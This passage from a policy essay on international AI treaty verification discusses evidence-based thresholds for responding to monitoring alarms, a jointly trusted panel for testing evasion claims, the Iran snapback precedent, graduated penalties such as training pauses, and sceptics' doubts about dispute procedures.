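One way to set standards is to require more proof for more harmful responses. Let F be the harm a response does if the accused is innocent, and M the harm it prevents if the accused is guilty. The response is worthwhile if the probability of cheating is above:

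F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose that M is 20 for each of the following responses. The values are only illustrative.

| Response | F | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private question | 1 | 5% |
| Inspection | 5 | 20% |
| Suspending chip sales | 20 | 50% |
| Ending the agreement | 80 | 80% |

After one alarm from the sensor in the earlier examples, the trusting official thinks cheating is 47% likely, enough to justify an inspection but not a suspension of chip sales. The suspicious official thinks it is 89% likely and would end the agreement. A standard based on probability therefore does not reduce their disagreement.

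A treaty could instead set a standard for the evidence. Both officials accept that the alarm is eight times as likely if the other side is cheating as if it is complying. The treaty might allow an inspection when the evidence is at least five times as likely under cheating as under compliance, and a suspension of chip sales when it is at least fifty times as likely. One alarm would then justify an inspection, and two independent alarms, which together are 64 times as likely under cheating, would justify a suspension. The officials could apply this rule without agreeing on how much to trust the other country.

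The parties to a treaty would need to know how often a monitoring sensor is wrong. Daley proposes that a jointly trusted panel test claims about how a state could evade monitoring, much as the Joint Verification Experiment tested claims about Soviet bombs. The parties would agree in advance on which capabilities to assume a cheating state has. The testers would disclose their funding, and others would repeat their work. The panel would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep its methods secret to avoid teaching anyone how to cheat.

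The panel would make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable trick as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. It would achieve little if one side distrusted it, and a cheat might find a trick the panel had not tested. Scientists preparing the nuclear test ban spent two decades on similar shared work, which is far too slow for AI. Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises before governments have fixed their positions.

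### Penalties that can be undone

When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, other governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if it cheated, even if Russia or China objected. They devised a procedure, known as snapback, that let any participant notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

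The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides reached no agreement. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months won only four of the Council's 15 votes, and the sanctions returned the following night.

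Snapback bypassed the veto, as its designers had intended. But Russia and China declared the sanctions void, so Iran could still hope to trade with them. Snapback also had faults that an AI agreement should avoid. It restored six sanctions resolutions at once, with no milder option. The right to use it would have expired that October, which pushed the Europeans to act while talks were still possible. Lifting the sanctions again would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so a mistake would be hard to correct. The episode also doesn't show whether snapback can save a working agreement, because the United States had left this one seven years earlier.

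For AI, Daley suggests graduated penalties such as extra inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market. The MIRI draft allows its council to order more monitoring, make a state give up chips or call for sanctions. The earlier version also has a gentler measure, which lets its agency ask for saved copies of a model during training and order a pause if the model looks dangerous. The parties could use the same power during a dispute. Developers can resume from a saved copy, so a mistaken pause would delay their work without destroying the model.

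The parties would have to decide what happens if the judges cannot agree. If the pause continued, a rival could block a decision to delay an honest company indefinitely, but if it lapsed after a week, a guilty state could block a decision and carry on training. Neither rule would help with a secret training run that inspectors had not found.

### When a party no longer wants the agreement

Sceptics think all these procedures work only between governments that want to keep an agreement. The INF Treaty had a commission for compliance disputes, but it met only twice about the 9M729 and settled nothing. Russia protected Syria at the Security Council, and a powerful state could shelter an AI developer in the same way. On this view, a state that has decided to cheat will answer each question on the last permitted day, object to the inspectors and ask for another hearing.

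Defenders reply that the procedures allow time to investigate and expose bad faith. That time was valuable in the dispute over Kumchang-ri, when North Korea's plutonium freeze held while American officials negotiated a visit and found empty tunnels. Clear obligations can also make a state's refusal evidence of cheating. Suppose a guilty state would refuse an inspection 80% of the time, and an innocent one would refuse 40% of the time to protect its secrets. A refusal would then raise the trusting official's estimate that the state is cheating from 47% to only 64%. If filtering those secrets out of the inspection reduced innocent refusals to 10%, a refusal would raise the estimate to 88%.

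Exposure can help other governments agree on a response, and it makes them less likely to punish a state that has only been slow or secretive. It does not always change behaviour, as North Korea showed in 1993.

Delay also helps a cheat, who could finish a forbidden training run at a large data centre during a month of questions and hearings. The sceptics are therefore right about any procedure that lets a suspected run continue until the judges decide.
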